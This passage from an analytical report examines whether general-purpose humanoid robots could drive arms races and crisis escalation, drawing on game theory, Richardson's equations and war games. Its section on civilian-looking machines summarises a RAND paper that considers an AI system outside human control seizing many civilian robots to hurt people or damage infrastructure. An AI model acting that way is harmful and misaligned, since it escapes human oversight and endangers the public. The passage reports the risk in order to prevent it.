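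This advantage disappears if the rival often mistakes restraint for arming. With a 10% chance of such a mistake, the first country needs to be 56% sure. With a 25% chance, it needs to be 67% sure, the same as when neither country could see the other's choice. At 50%, it would need to be certain. Such mistakes are a real danger with robots because a new humanoid factory looks much the same whether it supplies warehouses or infantry battalions.

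Acemoglu and Wolitzky also model countries that face this choice repeatedly. Two peaceful countries eventually learn to trust each other if both can see when one has misread the other, but they can fall into a permanent conflict if one cannot tell that its restraint looked like arming. Governments would therefore benefit from knowing what rivals had concluded about their robot programmes, as well as what those rivals were building.

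*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, discusses Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. Kydd argues that a state can show it is trustworthy by taking a risk that an untrustworthy state would refuse, though the risk must be small enough that a peaceful state would dare to take it. With robots, a government might stop holding large exercises in which its army takes over civilian machines. An aggressor would lose practice it needed for an attack, while a state with no such plans would lose less. But this would reassure a rival only if the rival could tell that the exercises had stopped.

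In Kydd's model, two peaceful states can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other at the start. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this in a laboratory with 321 people, nearly all undergraduates. They paired the players at random, made each benign or hostile, and told them only how likely their partner was to be benign. The players in each pair chose twice whether to cooperate, and the experimenters varied how much money was at stake in the first round.

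Reassurance worked in the way Kydd expected, but less well. Benign players made up less than 60% of those who cooperated in the first round when it was worth only a fifth as much as the second, and nearly 85% when it was worth twice as much. Cooperation was therefore better evidence of good intentions at the higher stakes, but fewer players risked it. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were in between. Even at those stakes, such pairs ended up in conflict 60 to 80% of the time when players began with only a one-in-three chance that their partner was benign.

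Students playing for a dollar are poor stand-ins for governments, which have advisers, intelligence services and far more to lose. But the players knew the payoffs exactly and saw each other's choices without error. Those conditions favoured Kydd's model, and states judging each other's robots would have neither.

### How one build-up feeds another

The assurance game treats arming as a single choice, but a build-up usually takes years. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, described the process with two equations, which Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets out as follows:

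d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of arms, and the left-hand sides show how fast those levels are changing. Each equation has three terms:

- The reaction terms, *ky* and *lx*, describe how strongly each country builds in response to the other's arms.
- The restraining terms, −*ax* and −*by*, describe how the cost and fatigue of keeping up its own forces slow a country down.
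- The grievance terms, *g* and *h*, describe hostility that does not depend on the other side's arms. They are negative if a country is content.

The build-up levels off if the product of the restraining coefficients, *ab*, is greater than the product of the reaction coefficients, *kl*. If *kl* is greater, any rise above the balance point leads to further increases.

If two identical countries have restraining coefficients of 1 and grievances that would each add 10,000 robots a year, reaction coefficients of 0.5 leave each country with 20,000 robots. Reaction coefficients of 0.9 leave each with 100,000, and at 1.1 the numbers grow without limit. Fairly small changes in how strongly governments react can therefore have very large effects. A calm country can also steady a nervous one, because stability depends on the product of their reaction coefficients. If these are 2 and 0.3, the product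 is 0.6, which is below 1, so the build-up still settles.

*Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, points out that two contented countries, meaning those with negative grievance terms, can also race if they react too strongly to each other. Suppose the reaction coefficients are 1.1 and each country's contentment alone would remove 2,000 robots a year. Their forces shrink if both start with fewer than 20,000 robots and grow without limit if both start with more. Richardson suspected that much so-called aggression was "really only defensiveness".

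Civilian robots could push two countries past such a tipping point. If each government counts its neighbour's warehouse humanoids as arms, ordinary economic growth may raise both totals above 20,000 even if neither army orders any. The restraining coefficients would probably also be smaller, because a civilian humanoid can pay for itself, while a tank in storage costs money every year.

Richardson tested his model on the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. When he plotted each year's growth against the total, the points lay close to a straight line, as the model predicts, but there were only four of them. Smith adds that the same pattern could arise if each country's own arms industry drove its spending, or if both sides were reacting to a third country. Later statistical work has found little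 evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to fit such an equation between 1962 and 1997, but the relationship broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

Richardson's equations include no budget limit or decision to go to war, and they assume that neither government plans ahead. Richardson said that they described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They also assume that each extra weapon takes a country at least as much effort as the last. This may be wrong for robots, because software that is expensive to write costs almost nothing to copy. Smith describes an argument by the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that technologies with such increasing returns can have several balance points, some at low levels of arms and some at high levels. If so, an arms-control agreement might move two countries from a high balance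 point to a low one, where they would stay.

The model assumes that each country reacts only to arms its rival already has. Its biggest omission for precautionary arming is that a cautious government would also react to the robots its rival could deploy before the government had time to respond.

### Conversion time and latent force

Suppose a country has 100,000 civilian humanoids, and 20,000 of them are strong and sturdy enough for military work. If its workshops can convert 1,000 a week, converting all 20,000 takes 20 weeks. At 5,000 a week, it takes 4.

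A civilian stock counts as latent force if its owner could turn it into military strength before a rival could respond. Suppose the neighbour needs ten weeks to raise an adequate defence. At the slower rate, it would face 10,000 converted robots by the time it was ready. At the faster rate, it would face all 20,000 after four weeks and would have to survive six more before it was ready. The country has the same number of humanoids in its warehouses in both cases, but only the faster rate gives the neighbour a strong reason to arm in advance. In the assurance game, a rival's short conversion time increases a state's losses if it alone holds back, which raises the threshold towards 6/7.

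The scarcest input limits how fast an army can arm its robots. If workshops can convert 5,000 robots a week but factories can make only 1,000 gun mounts a week, arming 20,000 robots takes 20 weeks. If the army buys and stores 20,000 mounts in peacetime, arming the robots takes only 4 weeks, but a rival counting robots would see no change.

RethinkX, a think tank that expects robots to transform the economy, argues in *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* (2026) that new software and the right equipment could move a robotic workforce into military roles "in an afternoon". However, most of the work of conversion would be in adding weapons, hardening and secure command and control, which RethinkX concedes combat would require.

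Converting a civilian robot to military work may take only an afternoon for some jobs. A humanoid that loads lorries for a supermarket could load them at an army depot with little more than a new map and new orders, which would free soldiers for other work. The same robot is much further from being able to fight.

Before a general-purpose robot could be used in combat, it would need a weapon that it could aim and fire reliably, and the army would have to test how it behaved near friendly troops and civilians. Software can improve its aim, but adding a gun mount or strengthening a weak wrist requires new hardware. The robot would also need protection against mud, rain and shrapnel. Armour adds weight, which shortens battery life and can make a two-legged robot lose its balance.

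Power could be a bigger obstacle than weapons. At Alex's rate of a dozen batteries a day, 20,000 robots working around the clock would use 240,000 batteries daily. Working eight hours a day, they would still use 80,000, and the lorries carrying them to the front would be good targets.

Civilian robots also receive software through systems that their manufacturers control. An army would need its own secure link and the power to approve updates, or an enemy might disable thousands of robots at once. Getting that control would be especially hard if the robots came from a foreign company, and hardest if that company was in the enemy's country. A large stock of imported humanoids may therefore provide much less latent force than the same number built at home.

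Maintenance affects how many converted robots an army can use. Suppose 10% of the working robots break down each week and nobody repairs them. Converting 1,000 a week for 20 weeks would leave about 8,800 working robots instead of 20,000. Converting 5,000 a week for four weeks would leave about 17,200. Without mechanics and spare parts, an army that converts its robots slowly may never have a working force as large as its original stock suggests.

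Finally, the army would need a doctrine, an agreed way of fighting with the robots. Commanders would have to learn through exercises how far to trust the robots and what to do when they lost contact with them.

A software update alone is therefore far from enough to turn warehouse humanoids into infantry. But an army could do much of the other work in peacetime, by testing weapons, storing parts and training a small number of units. The final step might then be quick. A government would learn more about a neighbour's latent force from these preparations than from the number of humanoids in the neighbour's warehouses.

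### When waiting is the better choice

Arming early also uses money that a country could later spend on better machines. The option value of waiting is what a country gains by delaying a decision until it knows more.

Suppose a robot force costs $100 million today. In two years an equally capable force will cost $60 million, and there is a 50% chance that the country will still need one. Waiting therefore costs $30 million on average, $70 million less than buying now. But a rival might exploit the country's weakness in the meantime, causing a $1 billion loss. If buying now would prevent that loss, waiting is better as long as the chance of the loss is below 7%. The table shows how changing each assumption on its own affects this limit.

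| Assumption | Average saving from waiting | Waiting is better if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $70 million | 7% |
| Today's robots would prevent only half the loss | $70 million | 14% |
| Today's robots will be obsolete in two years | $100 million | 10% |
| Late buyers pay twice as much | $40 million | 4% |

Waiting is more attractive when the technology is immature, because an early force provides less protection for the same money, and when it becomes obsolete quickly, because the country may have to buy the force twice. Both conditions currently apply to humanoids. The robot that collapsed at Quantico would have provided little protection, and manufacturers are still changing the most important components, which are the batteries, hands and software.

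The disadvantage of entering late is harder to judge because it depends on whether a country makes its own robots. A country with its own robot factories and engineers should lose little by waiting, since it can watch others make expensive mistakes and then copy what works. A country that imports its robots may find in a crisis that its supplier has stopped selling or that other governments are ordering at the same time, so it might reasonably buy some early even if they are not very good.

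Hedging with small trials and stockpiles of parts makes late entry cheaper, but it also shortens a country's conversion time, so a neighbour may not be able to tell whether the country is preparing to wait safely or to arm quickly.

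## How particular robot capabilities could cause escalation

A country that cannot tell whether its neighbour is hedging or arming may buy robots of its own. Buying them is expensive but does not start a war. A conflict escalates, meaning that it grows in intensity or scope, only when someone decides to shoot or lets a machine make that decision.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) distinguish two kinds of instability. In arms-race instability, one side's new weapons lead the other to respond, and the first side then deploys even more. In crisis instability, weapons give a government a reason to attack quickly, before it has had time to collect reliable information and think. Each can worsen the other. Missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads came out of an arms race and made crises more dangerous, while fear of surprise attack encouraged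 states to build nuclear-armed submarines. But a neighbour's large stock of factory robots could keep a country arming for years without giving it a reason to attack on a particular day.

Altmann and Sauer belong to a campaign group, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and their article argues for a ban on autonomous weapons. The political scientist Michael Horowitz covered much of the same ground in *When Speed Kills* (2019). According to GovAI's summary of his talk, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he concentrated on how autonomous weapons speed up operations and reduce human control over choices in battle. After two years in the Pentagon, he returned to the question in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), where he set out the arguments on both sides and concluded that nobody yet has the evidence to choose between them. These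 writers mostly have drones, missiles and submarines in mind, so their arguments may not apply to walking robots.

### Speed and opposing autonomous systems

Altmann and Sauer imagine two armies that place autonomous swarms, large groups of coordinated drones, close to each other during a crisis. A swarm that waits too long could be destroyed, so each army programs its own to dodge or shoot back at the first sign of attack. One side's software then mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, and its swarm fires. The other swarm responds to this real attack, and the fighting spreads before either government knows it has begun. The armies could not have tested in advance how their swarms would interact, because neither has the other's software.

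Their evidence that such runaway reactions happen comes from commerce. In April 2011, two Amazon sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million. Nobody bought it, and one seller eventually stepped in. In the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, automatic rules suspended high-speed trading and stopped the fall. No authority could suspend a fight between two armies in the same way. During the Cold War, people caught several false warnings of nuclear attack, but they had at least ten minutes to check because even the fastest missiles took that long to arrive.

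The risk of an accidental fight also grows with the number of robots. Suppose each pair of opposing robots has a 1-in-10,000 chance per day of starting a fight by mistake. With one pair, the chance of at least one accidental fight in a 30-day crisis is 0.3%. With 100 pairs, it is about 26% if the mistakes are independent. Robots that share software might all make the same mistake at once, which would make accidents rarer but much larger.

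This escalation mechanism requires both sides to have autonomous weapons, place them close together and let them fire without human approval. Altmann and Sauer accept that it would not operate against an opponent without such weapons.

Horowitz is more concerned with how speed affects leaders. In a seminar summarised in NTI's *Risky Business*, he said that fighting at machine speed can bring defeat sooner as well as victory. A government may fear losing a conventional war so quickly that it has no time to make a reasoned decision about its nuclear weapons. It might then plan to launch them on warning, before an enemy's missiles land, or authorise subordinates in advance to fire them. Either policy makes a false alarm far more dangerous.

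His 2026 article gives several reasons to doubt that this will happen. Leaders dislike limiting their own options, especially over nuclear weapons, and armed forces test their systems because they want them to work. War plans already allow for sudden conventional defeat. Software that detects a launch sooner could also give a leader more time to think.

Horowitz tries to reconcile the two sides by describing how trust in a technology changes. At first people often trust it too much. In 2003, American crews of the Patriot air-defence system trusted it when it misidentified aircraft, and they fired on friendly planes. After such accidents people may trust the technology too little, even as it improves, until experience teaches them what it can do. On this account, the most dangerous period is when armies are keen enough to deploy autonomous weapons that still make serious mistakes. Other specialists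 are more worried. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that the world was moving towards a "battlefield singularity", when war becomes too fast for people to keep up.

Humanoids alone would add little to this danger. Alex would take more than a minute to cross a 100-metre field at its stated minimum speed. Two armed humanoids at a border post could start shooting at each other instantly, but the fight would spread quickly only if their network also controlled drones, missiles or artillery.

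Speed also encourages arming in peacetime, because no army wants the slower software. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, said the United States would let machines make lethal decisions only where events moved faster than people could react, but might have to reconsider if a rival delegated more. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denies that an AI arms race exists, but warns that believing in one could lead competitors to skimp on testing. That belief alone could therefore leave armies with unreliable robots in a crisis.

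### Robots that a government can afford to lose

Altmann and Sauer argue that unmanned systems lower the political risk of using force, especially in democracies, because they keep soldiers out of danger. *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* suggests that such systems would appeal most to rich, ageing countries whose people are averse to conflict.

The side without robots might escalate by other means. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) warns that defenders facing an army of machines may turn to terrorism or other irregular attacks to deter it. If they cannot kill the invader's soldiers, the invader's civilians may be the only people they can threaten. The paper recommends requiring armies to keep a significant number of people on the battlefield.

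The expendability of robots could make escalation more likely only if fear of casualties was holding the government back and robots take over the dangerous jobs. Current humanoids would still need people nearby to repair them and deliver batteries. An army that sent robots into a building could still lose the drivers and mechanics waiting outside.

Losing robots rather than soldiers may also calm a crisis, because the public may not demand revenge for a wrecked machine as it would for a dead soldier. Researchers have begun to test this in experiments. Supporters of autonomous weapons, whose case Altmann and Sauer summarise, add that a robot could wait longer before returning fire because it has no fear or instinct to protect itself.

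Robots could cause more small clashes while making each one less likely to escalate. Suppose two countries have 10 border clashes a year, each with a 3% chance of leading to war. If robots triple the number of clashes, the overall risk of war falls only if the chance per clash drops below about 1%. Nobody knows how much real robots would change the number of clashes or the chance that each leads to war.

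Expendability gives some governments another reason to arm, unrelated to foreign enemies. Horowitz points out that autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, who might refuse an order or join a coup. A small group of loyalists could run a large robotic force from a few command posts. Autocrats may at first be reluctant to delegate to machines, but Horowitz expects their distrust of people to outweigh that reluctance in the long run. General-purpose robots would suit this purpose better than missiles, since a ruler who fears his own army needs guards at the palace and the television station. Neighbours would see a growing robot army and might not believe that it was mainly for domestic use.

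### Rapid mass production

In October 2016 the US Department of Defense demonstrated a swarm of 103 small Perdix drones, which it hoped to 3D-print in large batches. Altmann and Sauer argue that cheap drones of this kind give an army a strong incentive to strike first, because they are easy to replace, risk no pilots and can overwhelm a defence from many directions. They stress that the incentive comes from these traits combined, and that low cost alone does not make a weapon more likely to be used.

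One country may be able to build humanoid robots much faster than another. This is a more plausible danger than 3D printing them, because a printer cannot produce a complete, working humanoid. Suppose two rival countries each have 10,000 military robots, but the larger country can build 2,000 a month and the smaller one 500.

| | Larger producer | Smaller producer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 to 1 |
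| After six months | 22,000 | 13,000 | 1.7 to 1 |
| After a year | 34,000 | 16,000 | 2.1 to 1 |

If the side that produces fewer military robots thinks war is coming anyway, its chances are best if it fights now, before its rival's lead grows. It would have the same incentive to fight early if its rival had many civilian robots that could be quickly converted to military use, because the rival could then gain a lead in weeks.

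But production capacity can also make an attack pointless. If the smaller country destroyed 5,000 robots in a surprise attack, the larger one could replace them in two and a half months. A country that can replace its losses from a first strike has less reason to panic in a crisis. It can do this only while its factories survive, so an enemy would want to hit them early. If the same factories also made warehouse robots, the war would damage civilian industry almost at once.

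Mass production is probably a stronger cause of peacetime arming than of sudden escalation, because a state cannot build a robot industry during a crisis and has to start years ahead. Rossiter and Layton (2024), in *Warfare in the Robotics Age*, describe how states in intense competition fear that passing up even an outlandish project could let the other side win. That fear could lead a government to subsidise robot factories long before it had a use for armed robots.

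A state's rivals might not respond to its robots with robots of their own. In *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis* (2020), the US research organisation RAND expected Russia to invest in other capabilities instead of trying to match American autonomous weapons. Rossiter and Layton suggest that states without access to advanced robots may develop cyberattacks or jamming to counter them. An analyst who looked only for matching robot orders could therefore miss an arms race already well under way.

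### Occupying and searching buildings

The prospect of keeping soldiers in a conquered country for years can deter an invader. If robots could replace those soldiers, a government might invade a country it would otherwise have left alone, or try to keep a city it had meant only to raid. Its neighbours would expect this and arm earlier. In a crisis, a defender might also fight harder at the border if it believed robots would make any lost territory almost impossible to recover.

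This mechanism depends more than any of the others on the distinctive abilities of general-purpose robots, because it requires legs to climb stairs and hands to open doors. Strategic writing on autonomous weapons offers little help in judging it. Altmann and Sauer note that such weapons are most advanced in the air and under water, where there are fewer obstacles. A robot in a crowded apartment block would face many obstacles.

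Robots could make an occupation easier to staff even if they replaced only some of the soldiers. For example, an army that runs 1,000 checkpoints around the clock, with six soldiers at each and three shifts a day, needs 18,000 soldiers. If robots took over four of the six places at each checkpoint, it would need 6,000, plus the people who maintain the robots. A government that could not find 18,000 soldiers for several years might be able to find 6,000.

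The main objection is that those remaining jobs may decide whether an occupation succeeds. Someone has to tell an insurgent from a frightened shopkeeper, persuade residents to give information, and settle disputes before they turn into riots. Simmons-Edler, Dong, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn that weapons using AI for targeting or battlefield decisions perform poorly in unfamiliar settings, and a foreign city has many of them. A robot that shot the wrong people could turn a quiet district hostile and increase the number of soldiers needed.

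Searching a building is still a development goal for Alex, so the immediate danger of escalation is low. But the incentive to prepare could appear before Alex reaches that goal, since leaders might act on a good demonstration in an empty building and discover the problem with crowds only after invading.

### Civilian-looking machines

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), another RAND paper, examines the risk that an enemy, or an AI system outside human control, could take over many civilian robots at once, such as those in warehouses or hospitals, and use them to hurt people or damage infrastructure. The paper's main concern is robots that combine high mobility, hands that can manipulate objects, and enough onboard computing to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

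The paper excludes robots that an enemy country builds itself and sends into battle, so it is weak evidence about armed humanoids in a conventional war. Its worst case also depends on AGI, and the paper acknowledges that experts disagree about when AGI might arrive. But its reasoning about generality applies to less capable AI too. A robot that can do more useful things can do more harmful things in the wrong hands. The paper gives the example of a hacked robot vacuum cleaner, which could do much less damage than a hacked humanoid.

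This could cause escalation between states only if one government suspected another of controlling the machines. If a country imported most of its humanoids from a rival and several of them injured people at a port during a crisis, the cause might be a faulty update, a criminal or the rival's intelligence service. The government may have to decide whether to retaliate before it knows which. The rival might also be tempted to act first if it had prepared a way to sabotage the robots, because it would lose that option as soon as the other side disconnected them.

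States could also disguise military machines as civilian ones. In 2025 Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb used lorries to carry hidden attack drones close to Russian air bases. A country that expected a similar attack by humanoids might seize or shoot at ordinary delivery robots near its bases. The government of the robots' owners might treat that as an attack on its property or citizens.

Vermeer and colleagues think that robots' benefits will outweigh their risks in most settings, and that existing security practices, properly applied, could deal with many of the risks. They suggest keeping even simple robots out of the most sensitive places, such as military command centres, and giving each robot only the abilities its job requires. They would also ban weapons on civilian robots. But they warn that even law-abiding manufacturers might design robots that follow the wording of a ban but not its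 purpose, and that inspections might be hard to scale to so many machines.

In peacetime, the same fear gives states a reason to build their own robots. Vermeer and colleagues advise the United States to consider protecting its robotics industry because Chinese dominance could bring espionage and sabotage. Although this advice is defensive, a larger American robot industry would also increase the number of machines the US military could use, and Chinese planners would have to take that into account.

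### Threats to command posts and retaliatory forces

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If a government thinks an enemy could destroy its missiles or cut off its leaders, it may launch early or hand control to people and machines that can act faster.

Altmann and Sauer suggest that drone swarms could attack antennas, sensors, air intakes and leaders. The possibility of such an attack would make both sides more nervous, even if the attacker did not expect to disarm its enemy completely. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises a related concern that widespread sensors, AI analysis and accurate conventional missiles may together put mobile nuclear launchers at risk. A state could then threaten another's nuclear forces without using nuclear weapons.

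Horowitz doubts that finding a launcher is enough, because the attacker must track many launchers at once, pass on their positions and hit them all before they move. Following a missile submarine in real time also remains hard, since small underwater drones have limited power and communication through water is poor. A government might attack anyway if it were very confident in its technology, but missing even one submarine could lead to the loss of several cities.

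Horowitz expects states to avoid dangerous uses of AI if they are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear strike, but thinks those that feel vulnerable, perhaps North Korea or Pakistan, may be more tempted to automate. The risk of escalation is also higher where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, because an attack meant only to disrupt an army could look like the start of a nuclear strike.

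Humanoid robots would be too slow to hunt mobile missiles effectively. A launcher driving at 30 miles per hour covers five miles in ten minutes, while a humanoid such as Alex would cover just over half a mile. Humanoids might matter more inside a command post, where they could use their hands to open doors and disconnect equipment, but an enemy would first have to get them past the guards. A maintenance robot that already worked there would be a greater worry, so excluding robots from such sites is sensible. The wider threat to nuclear forces comes almost entirely from sensors, drones and missiles.

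### Behaviour after communications are lost

Altmann and Sauer explain that autonomous robots avoid the delay between a human's command and the machine's response, and can keep working when an enemy jams their radio link. But an army must decide in advance what the robots will do when nobody can reach them.

Each choice about what robots do when they lose contact carries risks. If they stop, an enemy can disable a whole force by jamming it, and a commander who expects that may order an attack while the link still works. If they carry on fighting, they may keep shooting after their government has agreed to a ceasefire, and the other side may think the breach is deliberate. Returning home could be just as confusing if the route passed through enemy positions.

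The Soviet Union's Perimeter system is an extreme example of planning for lost contact. According to most of the accounts Horowitz cites, if it detected signs of a nuclear attack, it would try to reach the general staff. If nobody answered, it would pass authority to launch nuclear weapons to local commanders. It was meant to make retaliation certain by treating silence as evidence that the leaders were dead. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

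The danger is much smaller for a humanoid with a rifle, partly because a robot with a two-hour battery cannot keep fighting on its own for weeks. Its owner can also program it to hold fire and stay where it is, much as Vermeer and colleagues recommend that a malfunctioning civilian robot move to a safe place and wait for someone to collect it. It is unclear whether commanders would leave that setting on if jamming were causing them to lose a battle.

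Horowitz notes that a government may struggle to convince a rival that a software failure was an accident, since outsiders cannot directly observe how autonomous a machine is. If the robot could be controlled remotely, the rival might reasonably assume that a person had fired the weapon. Even the owner of a disconnected robot might not know why it fired until engineers had recovered its records.

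### Which capabilities matter most

The table gives rough judgements for robots that work well enough to be useful in war. Today's humanoids would score lower in nearly every row, especially occupation. "Shared" means drones or missiles create much the same danger.

| Capability | Effect on peacetime arming | Effect in a crisis | Peculiar to general-purpose robots? | Evidence that would test it |
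|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and interaction | Moderate: pressure to delegate more decisions to software | High if both sides let machines fire | Shared | Exercises between separately built autonomous forces, with false signals added |
| Expendability | Moderate, and higher for rulers who distrust their soldiers | Unclear: more clashes, but perhaps less anger after each | Partly: robots could replace guards as well as pilots | How governments respond to lost robots and dead soldiers in similar incidents |
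| Mass production | High | Moderate if one side is falling behind | Partly: civilian sales can pay for the factories | Monthly output of usable robots, and how quickly factories recover from damage |
| Occupying and searching buildings | High once leaders believe it works | Moderate: invasion looks easier to sustain | Mostly | Trials in inhabited districts that count how many soldiers are still needed |
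| Infiltration or sabotage | Moderate: states want domestic suppliers | High if a rival controls robots at important sites | Partly: hands and mobility allow more kinds of harm | Audits of who can update the robots, and how governments handle unexplained accidents |
| Threats to command posts and nuclear forces | High for states with vulnerable arsenals | High for the same states | Shared, apart from robots working inside a site | Tests of whether an attacker can find, track and hit mobile launchers before they move |
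| Lost communications | Low to moderate: jamming encourages autonomy | Moderate, and higher for machines that can operate for days | Shared | Jamming trials that record whether robots stop, return or keep firing |

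## War games, survey experiments and simulated crises

No two governments have yet faced each other in a crisis with large forces of humanoids, but researchers can invent such a crisis and watch how people handle it. In a war game, players act as commanders or officials and decide how to respond to a scenario. In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups slightly different versions of the same story and compare their answers. The most informative of these studies involve aircraft and ships, and their results seem at first to conflict on whether uncrewed machines make a crisis more dangerous.

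### RAND's game of thinking machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a war game about a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all had large numbers of autonomous systems. An article published by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan retells the game move by move.

China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The American side launched a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the AI system that helped China's commanders make decisions. This achieved little because the carrier was not modern enough to rely on Laoshi. American and Japanese warships, with their missile defences set to full autonomy, then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, while China watched without intervening.

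China's AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not understand the purpose of this, and the blockade failed. China escalated to unrestricted submarine operations, which sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of their autonomous aircraft.

Nobody had died until then. Japan and the United States decided China had gone too far and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard. China replied with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. China declared victory and the game ended, but the American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

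RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In its account, confusion seems to have done at least as much damage as speed. The Americans could not work out what China meant by positioning a single destroyer outside a single port, even though this was not a fast move. China may also have thought that attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft were low-risk because they killed no one. Its opponents tolerated some of these losses, then responded with a lethal attack.

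Players also tried to show resolve by changing how autonomous their systems were. A rival cannot see this setting, so the signal works only if the rival believes what it is told. China's lack of reaction at the Senkakus gives little reason to think the signal worked.

The game also led RAND to expect escalation to be less likely, and mistakes less serious, when humans make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting. Humans then have time to intervene, and the loss of a machine creates less pressure to retaliate. The American and Japanese forces were mostly organised this way. China's were closer to the reverse, with AI making many of the decisions and sailors aboard the submarine that its enemies sank.

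The safer arrangement had a military drawback, because Japan and the United States spent much of the game reacting to China's moves. A government could conclude from this that it should hand more decisions to software, and so give up the arrangement that had made its forces less likely to escalate. A government with an army of human-operated robots would face the same temptation.

Because this was a single game, and the two sides differed in their aims and equipment as well as in their use of AI, it cannot show how much of the escalation came from letting machines decide. Other American players might have ignored the cargo ship, or another Chinese team might have overruled the AI's odd blockade.

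The Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution later ran a tabletop game about collisions between American and Chinese uncrewed vessels and aircraft in the Pacific. According to Breaking Defense (2024), the resulting report urged Washington to take the lead in writing rules to keep such collisions from escalating. Such rules are more clearly needed at sea, where uncrewed vessels from both countries may soon patrol the same waters, than for robots that stay on their own side of a border.

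### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Unlike RAND's game, *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) had a comparison group. Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist who also commands a US Air Force reserve squadron, ran the same crisis several times and changed only which aircraft the enemy shot down.

*Game of Drones* (2019) describes war games held at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard in autumn 2017. All 28 players had military experience, and half had worked in air defence or with drones. They were randomly assigned to seven teams. Each team acted as a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

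The scenario involved a territorial dispute between two fictional neighbours, Katunia and the American ally Dakastan. A Katunian missile brought down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage fell in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three learned that it was an MC-12 Liberty, a crewed aircraft, and that all four people aboard had died.

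| | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crewed aircraft (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned to send forces to recover remains or wreckage | 1, only if it was easy | 2 |
| Worried that retaliation could cause unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

The last two rows help explain the result. Both groups saw the dangers of escalating and of appearing weak, but they weighed them differently. Those who had lost a drone looked for a limited way to show resolve, such as sending fighter escorts with future flights, threatening sanctions or putting American forces on higher alert. One officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Players joked about the lost drone, and one suggested billing Katunia for it.

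Nobody on the three teams joked about the dead crew. The teams considered milder options, including an embargo and a cyberattack, but generally thought these were too weak a response to the killing of Americans. They still tried to limit the damage. One team chose to hit a single missile site from friendly airspace, and another picked aircraft hangars because it expected few people to be inside.

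Even with only seven teams, chance is an unlikely explanation for the split. If three of the teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they had lost, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed group about once in 35 times. Lin-Greenberg uses the recorded discussions, rather than statistics from so small a sample, to trace why each team chose as it did.

In the games, the people aboard the crewed aircraft died, so players could have been responding either to the deaths or to the fact that the aircraft was crewed. Lin-Greenberg separated these explanations in a survey experiment with 158 American military officers. Some read that the enemy had shot down a drone, while others read that it had shot down a crewed aircraft whose pilot had died, been captured or been rescued. The officers chose from five responses: doing nothing, a diplomatic protest, sanctions, a show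 of force, or a limited airstrike on the missile site.

On average, the officers wanted a milder response to the loss of the drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. They therefore seem to have treated an attack on people as more serious than an attack on a machine, even if nobody died. When a robot works beside soldiers, an enemy who destroys it and only frightens its operator may still provoke a strong response.

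If he split the officers evenly, about 40 read each version. Comparing groups of that size can reliably detect a difference of about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, if individual answers typically vary by about a point. The experiment could easily miss smaller differences, such as one between responses to the captured-pilot and rescued-pilot versions.

All the players and officers had American military backgrounds. A president might worry more about voters, and a Chinese or Indian general might respond differently. Most importantly, Katunia's actions were scripted. It never answered the American strikes or shot down a second drone, so the games measured only the first response to a single loss. RAND's players faced a live opponent who kept destroying machines, and the players eventually killed people in return.

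### How milder responses can go with more conflict

Lin-Greenberg acknowledges limits to his finding. He expects repeated attacks on drones to bring stronger responses, especially once the losses interfere with a state's operations. A state with a small fleet should reach that point sooner.

Restraint after the loss of a drone can also encourage the other side to attack. In a separate war game, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expect little retaliation. Drones can therefore lead to more incidents, both because their owners send them on more missions and because rivals are more willing to fire at them.

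In a hypothetical example of how these effects combine, the chance of a retaliatory strike after each loss falls from 90% to 10% when drones replace crewed aircraft.

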